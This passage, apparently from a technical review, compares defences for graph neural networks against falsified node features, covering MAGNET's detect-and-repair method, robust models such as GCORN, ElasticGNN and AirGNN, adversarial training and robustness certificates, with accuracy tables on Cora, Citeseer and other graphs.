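- Separate results for replaced rows, scattered changes and matched random flips, with the variation across data splits and targets.
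- The number of false alarms on the unattacked graph and on the attacked one.
- For an adaptive attack, what the attacker knew, which strategies the researchers tried, and both the damage and the recall at each budget.

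## Does replacing flagged entries protect the classifier?

Replacing flagged entries can protect a classifier, at least from attacks designed without accounting for the defence. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, MAGNET's repair recovered between 51% and 94% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. Some of that gain came from smoothing the whole feature matrix, which requires no detector, and on Cora a method that flags nothing did about as well.

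### What to do with a flag

A defender can inspect a flagged entry, delete it, replace it with a prediction, or keep it but trust it less. The right choice depends mostly on how it affects clean entries flagged by mistake. On Cora, the illustrative detector from the previous section flagged about 2,330 altered entries and 38,770 clean ones.

If someone checks each flagged entry against the original paper, a false flag only wastes that person's time. At a minute per entry, though, checking 41,100 entries would take about 685 hours.

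Deleting a word sets its entry to 0. Absent words already have an entry of 0, so a false flag does harm only when it erases a present word. If all 38,770 false flags fell on present words, deletion would remove 79% of the words in Cora and leave the average paper with about four of its 18. Deletion also can't restore a word that the attacker removed. With continuous features, 0 may itself be an extreme value, such as an age of zero, so the column's average is a safer replacement.

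Graph neural networks seem to depend heavily on their input features. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network* (2025) compares them with older statistical models of networks when the features of half or all of the nodes are randomised. The graph neural networks were less robust, and the graph attention network (GAT) was among the most sensitive. Randomising a value is harsher than deleting it because a random value can mislead the model, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much deletion would harm performance.

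Imputation replaces the flagged entry with a prediction, such as the average of the neighbours' entries. If three of a paper's four neighbours contain a word, a false flag on that word changes its entry from 1 to 0.75, which is a small loss. If none of them contains it, the entry becomes 0, as it would with deletion.

Down-weighting keeps part of the observed value. If only 5.7% of flagged words are false, the precision in the earlier example, the replacement value with the smallest expected squared error is 0.943, so the defender should leave the words almost unchanged. Deleting them all would raise the average squared error from 0.057 to 0.943. But an attacker chooses words for the harm they do, while the effects of losing many genuine words may partly cancel out. A repair that makes the matrix less accurate could therefore still make the classifier more accurate.

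### How well can neighbours fill the gaps?

The best-known evidence that imputation loses little accuracy comes from research on missing data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature Propagation in Learning on Graphs*, Rossi, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) fill missing entries so that linked nodes differ as little as possible. The simplest version keeps the known entries fixed and minimises $x^\top Lx$, the measure of disagreement across links used earlier.

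Suppose two linked papers both lack a value for the same word, and each has three other neighbours with known values. All three of the first paper's neighbours contain the word, and none of the second's do. The best values are 0.8 for the first paper and 0.2 for the second. On seven benchmarks with 99% of the features missing, accuracy fell by only about 4% on average relative to complete data, for example from 80% to 76.8%. The method took ten seconds on a graph with about 2.5 million nodes.

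A few thousand false flags may harm a classifier even if it can do without 99% of its features, because flagged entries aren't a random sample. A detector based on residuals flags the entries that differ most from their predictions. If the defender fills them in with the same predictions, each entry changes by exactly its suspicion score, so the false flags fall on the genuine entries that imputation gets most wrong.

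Flags may also cluster around an altered node. *When Missingness Follows the Graph* (2026) examines missing values that cluster this way, as when sensors in one area fail together. Methods that spread values along links performed substantially differently on these gaps than on random ones. The paper proposes PEMix, which instead predicts missing features with a probabilistic model based on each node's position in the whole graph. PEMix might suit a defender with clustered flags, although the paper deals with missing values, not false ones.

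Neighbours are also a poor source of replacements where linked nodes differ. *Adaptive Node Feature Selection For Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a model that ignored the links could match or beat a graph network on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, three heterophilous graphs, meaning that linked nodes tend to have different labels. Those nodes may still have similar values for some features, though.

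### How MAGNET repairs the matrix

MAGNET combines imputation with smoothing. Given a keep-mask $M$, it looks for a repaired matrix $U$ that solves

$$\min_U\;\lVert\nu\,\mathcal W U\rVert_{p,G}+\tfrac12\lVert M\odot(U-X)\rVert_{q,G}^{q}.$$

The second term keeps $U$ close to the observed features $X$ only where $M$ is 1. Flagged entries contribute nothing to this term, so the repair can change them freely.

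The first term determines where it moves. $\mathcal W$ is a graph framelet transform, which splits each column of $U$ into a smooth part and details at several scales, from broad regional differences to differences between neighbours. The weights $\nu$ set how strongly the method penalises details at each scale. The repair favours a matrix with few details, so an isolated odd value tends to disappear unless the second term holds it in place. A word that is common in one part of the graph and rare in another can survive, because it needs large details only near the border between them.

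The subscript $G$ means errors at well-connected nodes count for more. The exponents $p$ and $q$ are settings. With $p=1$, the method adds up the sizes of the details, and with $p=0$ it counts the nonzero ones. With $q=2$, it squares the changes to trusted entries, and with $q=1$ it uses their absolute values.

To solve the problem, Zhou and colleagues use an inertial version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It introduces a second variable, $Z$, which should end up equal to $\mathcal W U$, and repeats three steps:

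1. Update $Z$ by shrinking all the details towards zero ($p=1$) or by removing only the small ones ($p=0$).
2. Update $U$ so that it fits both $Z$ and the trusted entries of $X$.
3. Update a correction that pushes $Z$ and $\mathcal W U$ closer together in the next round.

The inertial part carries some of the previous round's movement into the next one. Zhou and colleagues run 15 rounds and approximate the transform with polynomials to avoid computing the eigenvectors of a large graph.

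For $q=2$, the second step has a simple formula:

$$u_{ij}=\frac{m_{ij}x_{ij}+\gamma c_{ij}}{m_{ij}+\gamma},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the value that the current details suggest and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Suppose a paper contains a word, the details suggest 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 1. If the word is flagged, its new value is 0.1. If it is trusted, its new value is 0.55, so even trusted entries change. With $q=1$, a trusted entry keeps its exact value unless the suggestion differs from it by more than a threshold.

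Zhou and colleagues illustrate the repair on a photograph cut into 2,400 patches of 64 pixels, treating each patch as a node. They added noise to nine patches and gave MAGNET the correct mask. MAGNET smoothed mainly those patches, while a standard image denoiser blurred the whole picture.

### What detection adds

To measure how much the mask matters, Zhou and colleagues ran the repair with three masks. The first flags no entries, so the method only smooths. The second comes from the autoencoder described earlier. The third flags exactly the entries the attack changed. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The "no repair" column shows an undefended GCN.

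| Attack | Graph | No repair | Nothing flagged | Estimated mask | True mask | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row replacement | Cora | 69.06 | 75.88 | 76.81 | 78.48 | 81.26 |
| Row replacement | Citeseer | 57.58 | 59.22 | 64.79 | 68.55 | 71.77 |
| Row replacement | Pubmed | 67.69 | 68.97 | 75.41 | 75.63 | 79.01 |
| Row replacement | Coauthor-CS | 82.41 | 84.04 | 86.50 | 89.23 | 90.19 |
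| Row replacement | Wiki-CS | 65.44 | 70.83 | 72.40 | 75.50 | 77.62 |
| Metattack | Cora | 75.07 | 77.11 | 79.04 | 80.88 | 81.26 |
| Metattack | Citeseer | 55.32 | 62.49 | 67.40 | 67.46 | 71.77 |
| Metattack | Pubmed | 72.88 | 75.83 | 78.63 | 79.16 | 79.01 |

On Citeseer, row replacement lowered the classifier's accuracy by 14.2 percentage points. Smoothing without any flags recovered 1.6 points, and the estimated mask added another 5.6. A perfect mask would have added 3.8 more. The remaining 3.2 points were lost because the repair only estimates the original values, which a reviewer with the original papers could restore exactly.

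Detection mattered much less on Cora, where smoothing alone recovered 6.8 points and the estimated mask added only 0.9. On Coauthor-CS, a co-authorship network, the estimated mask added 2.5 points, a little under half of what a perfect mask would have added.

The estimated mask came within 0.6 points of the true mask on Pubmed under both attacks, and within 0.1 on Citeseer under Metattack. The autoencoder could have achieved this while missing many of the altered entries, if it found the most harmful ones or flagged clean entries whose smoothing happened to help the classifier.

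A defender with perfect detection could also do better than the true-mask result. In binary data such as Cora, Citeseer and Coauthor-CS, anyone who knew which entries had changed could flip them back and recover the clean matrix. With an imperfect mask, flipping is risky because every false flag on an absent word adds a false word to the paper. Flipping makes sense only if a flagged entry is more likely to have been changed than not.

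The published figures for Cora under row replacement are inconsistent. In the later version of the paper, the main comparison gives 79.07% for the estimated mask, but the best matching result in the comparison of settings is 76.81%. An earlier version gives 76.81% in the main comparison. The table above uses 76.81% because it is below the result for the true mask. Using 79.07% would put the estimated mask 0.6 points above the true mask and raise the apparent value of detection on Cora from 0.9 to 3.2 points.

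### The settings change the answer

Each Metattack figure in the table is the best result from four combinations of $p$ and $q$ for that mask and graph, so the masks are compared under different settings. The next table holds the settings fixed.

| Graph, under Metattack | $p$, $q$ | Nothing flagged | Estimated mask | True mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1, 1 | 75.07 | 78.18 | 79.99 |
| Cora | 1, 2 | 77.11 | 79.04 | 77.16 |
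| Citeseer | 1, 1 | 55.32 | 63.22 | 65.50 |
| Citeseer | 1, 2 | 62.49 | 67.40 | 67.33 |
| Pubmed | 1, 1 | 72.88 | 78.63 | 79.14 |
| Pubmed | 1, 2 | 75.83 | 74.47 | 75.04 |

With $q=1$ and nothing flagged, accuracy is identical to the undefended GCN's on all three graphs, presumably because the repair left the matrix unchanged. These rows therefore show the mask's contribution most clearly. The estimated mask raised accuracy by 3.1 to 7.9 points, and the true mask raised it more.

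With $q=2$, better detection didn't reliably help. On Cora, the true mask did barely better than no flags and almost two points worse than the estimated mask. On Pubmed, both masks did worse than smoothing alone. The estimated mask may have done better on Cora because its false flags led to more smoothing.

Zhou and colleagues recommend $p=1$ and $q=2$ when the quality of the mask is in doubt. But on Pubmed, switching to $q=1$ raised accuracy with the estimated mask from 74.47% to 78.63%. A defender doesn't know the true labels of the test nodes, so they would have to choose the settings using a validation set, whose features the attacker may also have altered.

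### Is the detector worth having?

The comparison between masks measures what detection adds to MAGNET, but the defender could instead use a method that flags no entries. One such method is ElasticGNN, which smooths while tolerating a few sharp differences between neighbours. On Cora under Metattack, it reached 79.25%, compared with 79.04% for MAGNET's estimated mask. The difference is well within the variation between runs, which is about half a point for each method.

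Under row replacement on Cora, ElasticGNN scored 77.74%. Whether that beats MAGNET depends on which of MAGNET's two published figures is right. On Citeseer, ElasticGNN came within 0.2 points of MAGNET under both attacks. The estimated mask added 5.6 points there under row replacement, but this is mostly an improvement on MAGNET's own smoothing, since ElasticGNN, a better smoother, achieved nearly the same result without a mask.

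The evidence for MAGNET is stronger on the other graphs. Under row replacement, MAGNET beat ElasticGNN by 4.2 points on Pubmed, 6.6 on Coauthor-CS and 8.2 on Wiki-CS. On the last two, ElasticGNN did worse than the undefended GCN.

All these attacks were large. In a separate test on Cora, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of altered entries from 0.1% (about 3,900 entries) to 1.25%, and MAGNET's advantage over an undefended GCN grew with the size of the attack. Six changes aimed at one paper would hardly affect average accuracy, whether or not the repair worked. A test of the repair against such an attack would have to measure how often the targeted paper keeps its correct label.

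An attacker who knows about the repair could also use it to remove genuine words. If a word is important to the target paper's classification and most of the paper's neighbours share it, the attacker could delete it from the neighbours' rows. The word would then look suspicious in the target's row, and imputation from the neighbours would remove it. The attacker would never have edited the target's row, and a reviewer who checked the word against the original paper would find that the entry was correct.

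### Newer repair methods

Most newer work on repairing attacked graphs deals with edges. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains an autoencoder separately from the classifier and uses it to rebuild a cleaner set of edges over several rounds. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) proposes ProGAP, which learns from one attacked graph and then adapts to new ones. The researchers attack the first graph themselves, so they know which edges are false. The same approach could produce training labels for feature entries, but ProGAP's labels are for edges.

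Features have received less attention. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* describes advances against feature attacks as "limited". *Compactness and Consistency* (2026), a paper on graph clustering, mentions T2-GNN, a 2023 method that recovers corrupted node attributes by transferring clean patterns from two teacher models to a student model. No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to locate individual altered feature entries and then repair them, so MAGNET's 2023 results are still the main evidence on whether this protects a classifier.

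## Can a graph neural network be robust without finding the altered entries?

A graph neural network can be partly robust without finding the altered entries. In robust graph learning, researchers build and train networks whose predictions change less when some features are false. One such network, GCORN, classified 71% of Cora's test papers correctly under a feature attack that reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy to 54%. The false entries remain in the data, so anyone who needs to correct them still has to find them.

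### Aggregation that resists odd values

A GCN averages over neighbours, so a false value always affects the result. ElasticGNN and AirGNN, two models from 2021, replace the plain average with the solution of a small optimisation problem. Both first pass each node's features through an ordinary neural network, then smooth the outputs along the links.

ElasticGNN penalises both the absolute and the squared differences between linked nodes. If each node has one value $x_i$ before smoothing and $f_i$ after it, the model minimises roughly

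$$\frac12\sum_i (f_i-x_i)^2+\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal E}\Big(\lambda_1|f_u-f_v|+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}(f_u-f_v)^2\Big).$$

The two penalties affect an unusual value differently. In the next table, a node starts with the value 1 and has four neighbours whose values stay fixed. The squared penalty uses $\lambda_2=1$ and the absolute penalty uses $\lambda_1=0.25$.

| Neighbours' values | Result with the squared penalty | Result with the absolute penalty |
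|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The absolute penalty removes a value that no neighbour shares, whether it is genuine or false, and keeps one that half of them share. The squared penalty shrinks both. Combining the two penalties smooths small differences while still letting a property change sharply at the border between two groups of nodes.

AirGNN instead decides for each node how much of its own input to keep. Let $x_i$ now be the node's input vector and $y_i$ the average over its neighbourhood. The updated vector is

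$$f_i=(1-\beta_i)\,x_i+\beta_i\,y_i,\qquad \beta_i=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{t}{\lVert y_i-x_i\rVert}\Big),$$

where $t$ depends on the model's settings. A node within distance $t$ of its neighbourhood keeps its own input. At a distance of $2t$ it keeps half, and at $10t$ only a tenth. The distance works like a suspicion score for the whole node, although the model uses it only for smoothing and never reports it. As with the neighbour residual, this goes wrong if the links are false or if neighbours normally differ.

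Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *You Can't Ignore Either*, tested AirGNN and ElasticGNN on graphs with false features and false links. They replaced feature rows at a rate of 50% and used Metattack to change links at a rate of 10%. On Cora, both models scored about 68%, compared with 56.5% for a GCN. On a graph of Amazon computer products, they scored 57.1% and 58.0%, compared with 68.4% for the GCN. Products in that graph have about 36 neighbours on average, so the GCN's averaging may already dilute a false row, and the other two models' extra smoothing may mostly erase useful differences.

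### Limiting how far the output can move

A different approach is to limit how strongly a model's output responds to its input. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, define a model's vulnerability as the probability that its output moves by more than $\sigma$ when someone draws a perturbed feature matrix at random from a permitted range. In this range, no row differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. For a GCN with $L$ layers, they prove that

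$$\text{vulnerability}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\;\hat w_G\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(l)}\rVert_\infty .$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of $W$, and $\hat w_G$ is the largest total weight of all walks of length $L-1$ starting from any one node. The bound is therefore higher for dense graphs, where a false value can travel along more routes. It applies to any number of perturbed nodes.

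An operator usually can't change the graph, but can control the weights. GCORN, the model that Abbahaddou and colleagues propose, pushes every weight matrix towards orthonormal columns, so that $W^\top W=I$. A matrix of this kind never makes a vector longer. In each forward pass during training, the program repeats the correction

$$\hat W\leftarrow \hat W\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-\hat W^\top\hat W\big)\Big),$$

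or a version with more terms. If the matrix were the single number 0.8, the first correction would give 0.944 and the second 0.995. The cost grows with the cube of the embedding size and doesn't depend on the number of nodes. SVD-GCN, the low-rank defence described earlier, needs on the order of $n^3$ operations.

The bound is more useful for designing a model than for guaranteeing its robustness. Suppose an attacker adds one word to a row of raw Cora data, so that $\epsilon=1$, every node has the same number of links, so that $\hat w_G=1$, and both weight norms are 1. The bound is then $1/\sigma$. A class probability can't move by more than 1, so $\sigma$ is at most 1 and the bound is at least 100%, which rules nothing out. Even with orthonormal columns, the norms in the theorem can exceed 1, because the absolute weights in a row of a layer with 16 outputs can add up to 4.

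GCORN did well in practice. The next table gives accuracy in percent under a white-box gradient attack on continuous features, with a perturbation rate of 15%. RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a point, which is meant to absorb perturbations. Parseval regularisation is an older method from image recognition for keeping weights nearly orthonormal.

| Graph | GCN | AirGNN | RGCN | Parseval | GCORN |
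|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| Citeseer | 52.3 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| Pubmed | 66.1 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Coauthor-CS | 71.3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| OGB-arxiv | 67.5 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

On Cora, Parseval regularisation alone gained 14.5 of the 17 points, so most of the benefit comes from controlling the weights in some way. On OGB-arxiv, GCORN's lead over a GCN is within the variation between runs, and AirGNN again did much worse than no defence. Under Nettack, GCORN classified 68.3% of the targets on Cora correctly, compared with 60.9% for a GCN and 66.7% for AirGNN. Each run has only 40 targets, so one target changes its accuracy by 2.5 points, and the 1.6-point gap between GCORN and AirGNN is small.

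Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate vulnerability by sampling random perturbations, and GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability. But a uniform random sample changes every entry slightly, so it rarely resembles an attack on six chosen words.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis defended in July 2025, restates this work in one chapter. It adds RobustCRF, which adjusts a trained model's predictions without changing the model, on the assumption that inputs close to one another should receive similar predictions.

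### Training on falsified features

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. In each round, the program looks for the feature changes that most increase the model's error, then updates the weights to reduce the error on the changed data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\Delta X\rVert_p\le\delta}\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_\theta(A,\,X+\Delta X)\big).$$

FLAG, a well-known version for graphs, takes several gradient steps on the features in each round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a feature change passes through the first layer as a simple sum,

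$$A(X+\Delta X)W=AXW+A\,\Delta X\,W,$$

so it has the same effect as adding $A\,\Delta X\,W$ to the hidden values. Their method, PerturbEmbedding, therefore perturbs the hidden values at every layer, and they report better robustness than with earlier methods. The reverse doesn't hold, however. Many changes to the hidden values don't correspond to any small set of changed words, so the model may spend effort on attacks that nobody could carry out.

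Robustness also depends on the limit $\delta$. A model trained against shifts of 0.01 in every entry has not been trained on a single entry that jumps from 0 to 1. Raising the limit has a drawback, which *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* explains by splitting the training error into two parts. Reducing the error from nodes that the perturbation doesn't reach favors accuracy on clean data, while reducing the error from nodes it does reach favors robustness.

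During adversarial training on a graph, altering a small share of the feature rows can affect many nodes. If every paper has four neighbours and there are no short loops, one altered row reaches 17 papers in a two-layer GCN. A hundred scattered rows could reach up to 1,700 of Cora's 2,708 papers. If the changes are also large, they may destroy the information needed to predict the labels, so the model learns from meaningless examples. Most methods therefore keep the perturbation budget low during training, which leaves the model exposed to stronger attacks.

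This is the paper's case for keeping its link purifier separate from the classifier, and it would also favour a separate entry detector.

ACGMAE, the masked autoencoder of Shen and colleagues, learns to reconstruct features that the training program has hidden or deleted. The program first picks some nodes at random and replaces their rows with a learned placeholder, and the model reconstructs the originals. The program then uses the gradient of the reconstruction error to choose further entries, changes them from 1 to 0, and has the model reconstruct the features again. The matrix that selects these entries has the same shape as a keep-mask, but a zero in it marks a word that the program deleted to simulate an attack, regardless of whether the word was false. The simulated attack only deletes words, whereas Nettack and similar attacks often add them.

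Under the Gaussian noise described earlier, ACGMAE scored 81.0% on Cora, compared with the GCN's 62.6%. The adversarial masking contributed little to this.

| Parts of ACGMAE in use | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic masked autoencoder | 71.7% | 61.1% |
| + adversarial masking | 72.5% | 64.2% |
| + reconstruction of links | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| + contrastive learning | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The largest gain came from contrastive learning, which compares the given graph with a second one that links papers with similar features. The model learns to give a paper similar descriptions in both graphs, and to rely less on neighbours that probably don't belong to the same group. ACGMAE's result is therefore weak evidence that training on deleted features helps, and it doesn't show whether such training helps against features an attacker chose to cause harm.

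### Cleaning features and links together

Most of the methods so far take the links as given. DA-GNN, discussed earlier, models how false features create false links. *You Can't Ignore Either*, by Yang and colleagues, proposes UGD, which alternates between cleaning the features and cleaning the links.

To judge a link between $u$ and $v$, UGD compares $v$'s features with the average features of $u$'s neighbours, then does the same with $u$ and $v$ swapped. It removes the link if the smaller of the two cosine similarities is below a threshold. Using the neighbours' average keeps $u$'s own false words out of the first comparison. But the second comparison uses $u$'s features directly, and one low similarity is enough to remove the link, so false words can still make a node lose genuine links. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting with a lower threshold.

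To clean the features, UGD uses a graph autoencoder:

$$\hat X=\beta X+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(X)).$$

The training error penalises both the distance of the reconstruction $\hat X$ from $X$ and differences between linked nodes. UGD moves every entry towards its reconstruction by the same proportion, so it doesn't need to identify which entries are false. The defender could use $|X-\hat X|$ as suspicion scores, but the paper doesn't test this.

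The next table gives results from the experiment with replaced rows and false links.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Amazon computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.5% | 42.1% | 68.4% |
| MAGNET | 69.7% | 52.6% | out of memory |
| UGD | 70.3% | 54.9% | 73.0% |
| UGD, cleaning features only | 69.7% | 54.4% | 72.8% |
| UGD, cleaning links only | 58.4% | 43.0% | 69.3% |

Nearly all of UGD's benefit comes from rebuilding the features. Its lead over MAGNET on Cora is smaller than the variation between runs, so a method with no mask did about as well as one with a mask.

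*TopFeaRe* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also combines features and links, but uses them only to judge the links. Its theory treats an attack as a disturbance of a dynamic system, and the defense as a search for a stable state to which the graph can return. The algorithm is simpler. It scores each pair of nodes by a weighted sum of two similarities, one between their features and one between the sets of nodes within two links of each. It deletes the links with the lowest scores, and restores a link if deleting it lowers certain measures of connectivity.

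TopFeaRe never changes a feature value. On Cora-ML, under Metattack at a 25% rate, Fan and colleagues report 79.2% accuracy for it, compared with 62.8% for GCN-SVD and 59.2% for GCN-Jaccard, which removes links between dissimilar nodes. These results show that features can help find false links. If the features were false, TopFeaRe could delete genuine links and would leave the false entries in place.

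### Guarantees for a single prediction

A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. The calculation is simplest in a linear model such as Nettack's surrogate, where the effects of separate feature changes add up. Suppose a paper's classification margin is 0.9 and the four most harmful changes to its words would reduce it by 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2. Any three changes reduce the margin by at most 0.75, so the prediction is certain to survive them, but four could reduce it by 0.95, which is enough to change the prediction.

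In a GCN with ReLU activations, the effects of different feature changes interact, and checking every combination takes too long. For binary features, Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate in 2019 that replaces the exact problem with an easier one. Solving it gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin, given limits on the number of changes per node and in total. If the bound is positive, no changes within those limits can alter the prediction, but a negative bound is inconclusive.

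Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. The operator makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and takes the majority vote. In a simplified version for Cora, the noise deletes each word that is present with a probability of 0.8. Suppose 95% of the copies vote for the same class and an attacker has added $r$ words within reach of the paper. In a share $0.8^r$ of the copies, the noise happens to delete all the false words, and these copies look exactly like noisy copies of the clean data. At worst, all the dissenting votes come from them, so the share of dissent on clean data is at most

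$$\frac{0.05}{0.8^{\,r}}.$$

This stays below one half for up to ten added words. The majority vote would therefore have been the same without them.

The guarantee is weaker if the attacker deleted words, covering at most two deletions. With three, noise would have removed the same words from only 51% of the copies of the clean data, which is too few to guarantee the result of the vote. Both guarantees require noise that leaves an average paper with only 3.6 of its 18 words in each copy. If the noise deleted only half the words, the limit for added words would fall from ten to three.

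Noise that only deletes words is a special case of Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann's 2020 method for discrete data, which can also add words and uses separate probabilities for additions and deletions. Separate probabilities matter in sparse data, because flipping 1% of all entries would add about 14 false words to a Cora paper that has 18 genuine ones. Abbahaddou and colleagues used this method to compare GCORN with a GCN on Cora, and GCORN had higher certified accuracy for every number of additions and deletions they tried.

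A certificate can't identify an altered entry because it covers every possible choice of altered entries. The calculation gives the same result for a matrix whether an attacker or an honest author wrote it. A certified prediction can also be wrong, since the proof only shows that it matches what the model would predict from clean features. These certificates treat the model's weights as fixed, so after a poisoning attack they would guarantee the stability of a model that learned from false data.

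### Where detection does better, and where it does worse

Detection has the clearest advantage when someone has to investigate, because none of the robust models above reports which words, payments or profile fields are false. The false values also remain in the database, where other models and people may use them. AirGNN's distances and UGD's reconstructions could point an investigator to suspicious rows or entries, but their designers measured classification accuracy, so nobody knows how many of those leads would be correct.

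Automatically repairing flagged entries can make the classifier less accurate on clean data, while only sending them to a reviewer can't. Robust training can also reduce clean accuracy, as Abbahaddou and colleagues observed with some constraints on weights, but it doesn't always. On unattacked Cora data, ACGMAE scored 85.0%, compared with 82.2% for a GCN.

Robust models often need less computation than a detector with a repair step. GCORN only adds some small matrix products to training. UGD ran faster than MAGNET, which ran out of memory on three of five graphs, including Pubmed, on Yang and colleagues' 24 GB graphics card. But adversarial training with three gradient steps on the features per update takes roughly four times as long as ordinary training, unless the program reuses gradients. Smoothing may need a thousand or more noisy copies to estimate the votes reliably. These comparisons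 leave out the time people spend checking a detector's false alarms.

The two approaches also suit different attacks. An attacker who shifts every feature slightly leaves no small set of entries to find, but GCORN's bound still applies. Abbahaddou and colleagues tested the extreme case of random noise on all features. On Cora, doubling the noise lowered GCORN's accuracy from 77.1% to 57.6% and a GCN's from 68.4% to 41.7%. GCORN's lead grew, but it still misclassified more than 40% of papers. Finding the altered entries can work better when the attacker makes a few large changes. GCORN misclassified about a third of the Nettack targets on Cora, whereas in an evasion attack, a reviewer who found and restored the six false entries would recover the original prediction.

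Neither approach is safe from an attacker who tailors the changes to it. The tests of seven graph defences described earlier included robust models as well as methods that clean the data. A differentiable model such as GCORN is at least easy to test, because an ordinary gradient attack already uses its weights. A detector with a threshold needs a custom attack, so a weak test can more easily make it look secure.

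### Using suspicion scores in training

A defender can use both approaches by letting the detector decide where the model needs to be robust. One way is to give each entry its own limit in adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{|\delta_{ij}|\le\epsilon_{ij}}\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_\theta(A,\,X+\delta)\big),\qquad \epsilon_{ij}=\epsilon_0+(1-\epsilon_0)\,s_{ij}.$$

Here the suspicion scores $s_{ij}$ run from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon_0$ is the small change that the simulated attacker may make to any entry, whatever its score. The attacker may freely add or remove a word with a score near 1, so the model learns not to depend on it. If the score is near 0, the model can rely on the word almost as usual. This might reduce clean accuracy less than training against large changes to every entry. Setting $\epsilon_0$ above zero gives a little protection against false entries that the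 detector missed.

However, the scores would have to be better than a simple residual. A residual is high for most genuine words in Cora, so a model that relied on it would learn to ignore much of its useful input. CoGBD already weights flagged nodes by their scores during training, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such weights for individual feature entries.

Detection could also make certificates more useful. If a paper has six false words and the defender finds and removes four, the certificate only has to cover the other two. But each genuine word the defender removes by mistake counts as a deletion, which the certificate must also cover. In the smoothing example, the guarantee for deletions alone covers at most two words, so a few false alarms could exceed it.

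A third option is to run a robust model beside an ordinary one and investigate the papers on which they disagree. With four neighbours per paper and two layers, a suspicious prediction depends on 17 rows, or 24,361 entries. A detector that wrongly flags one clean entry in a thousand would raise about 24 false alarms among these entries, compared with nearly 3,900 across all of Cora. The models may disagree for reasons other than an attack, and the search would miss an attack that fools both. But it would cover indirect attacks, because it includes the neighbours' rows as well as the target's.
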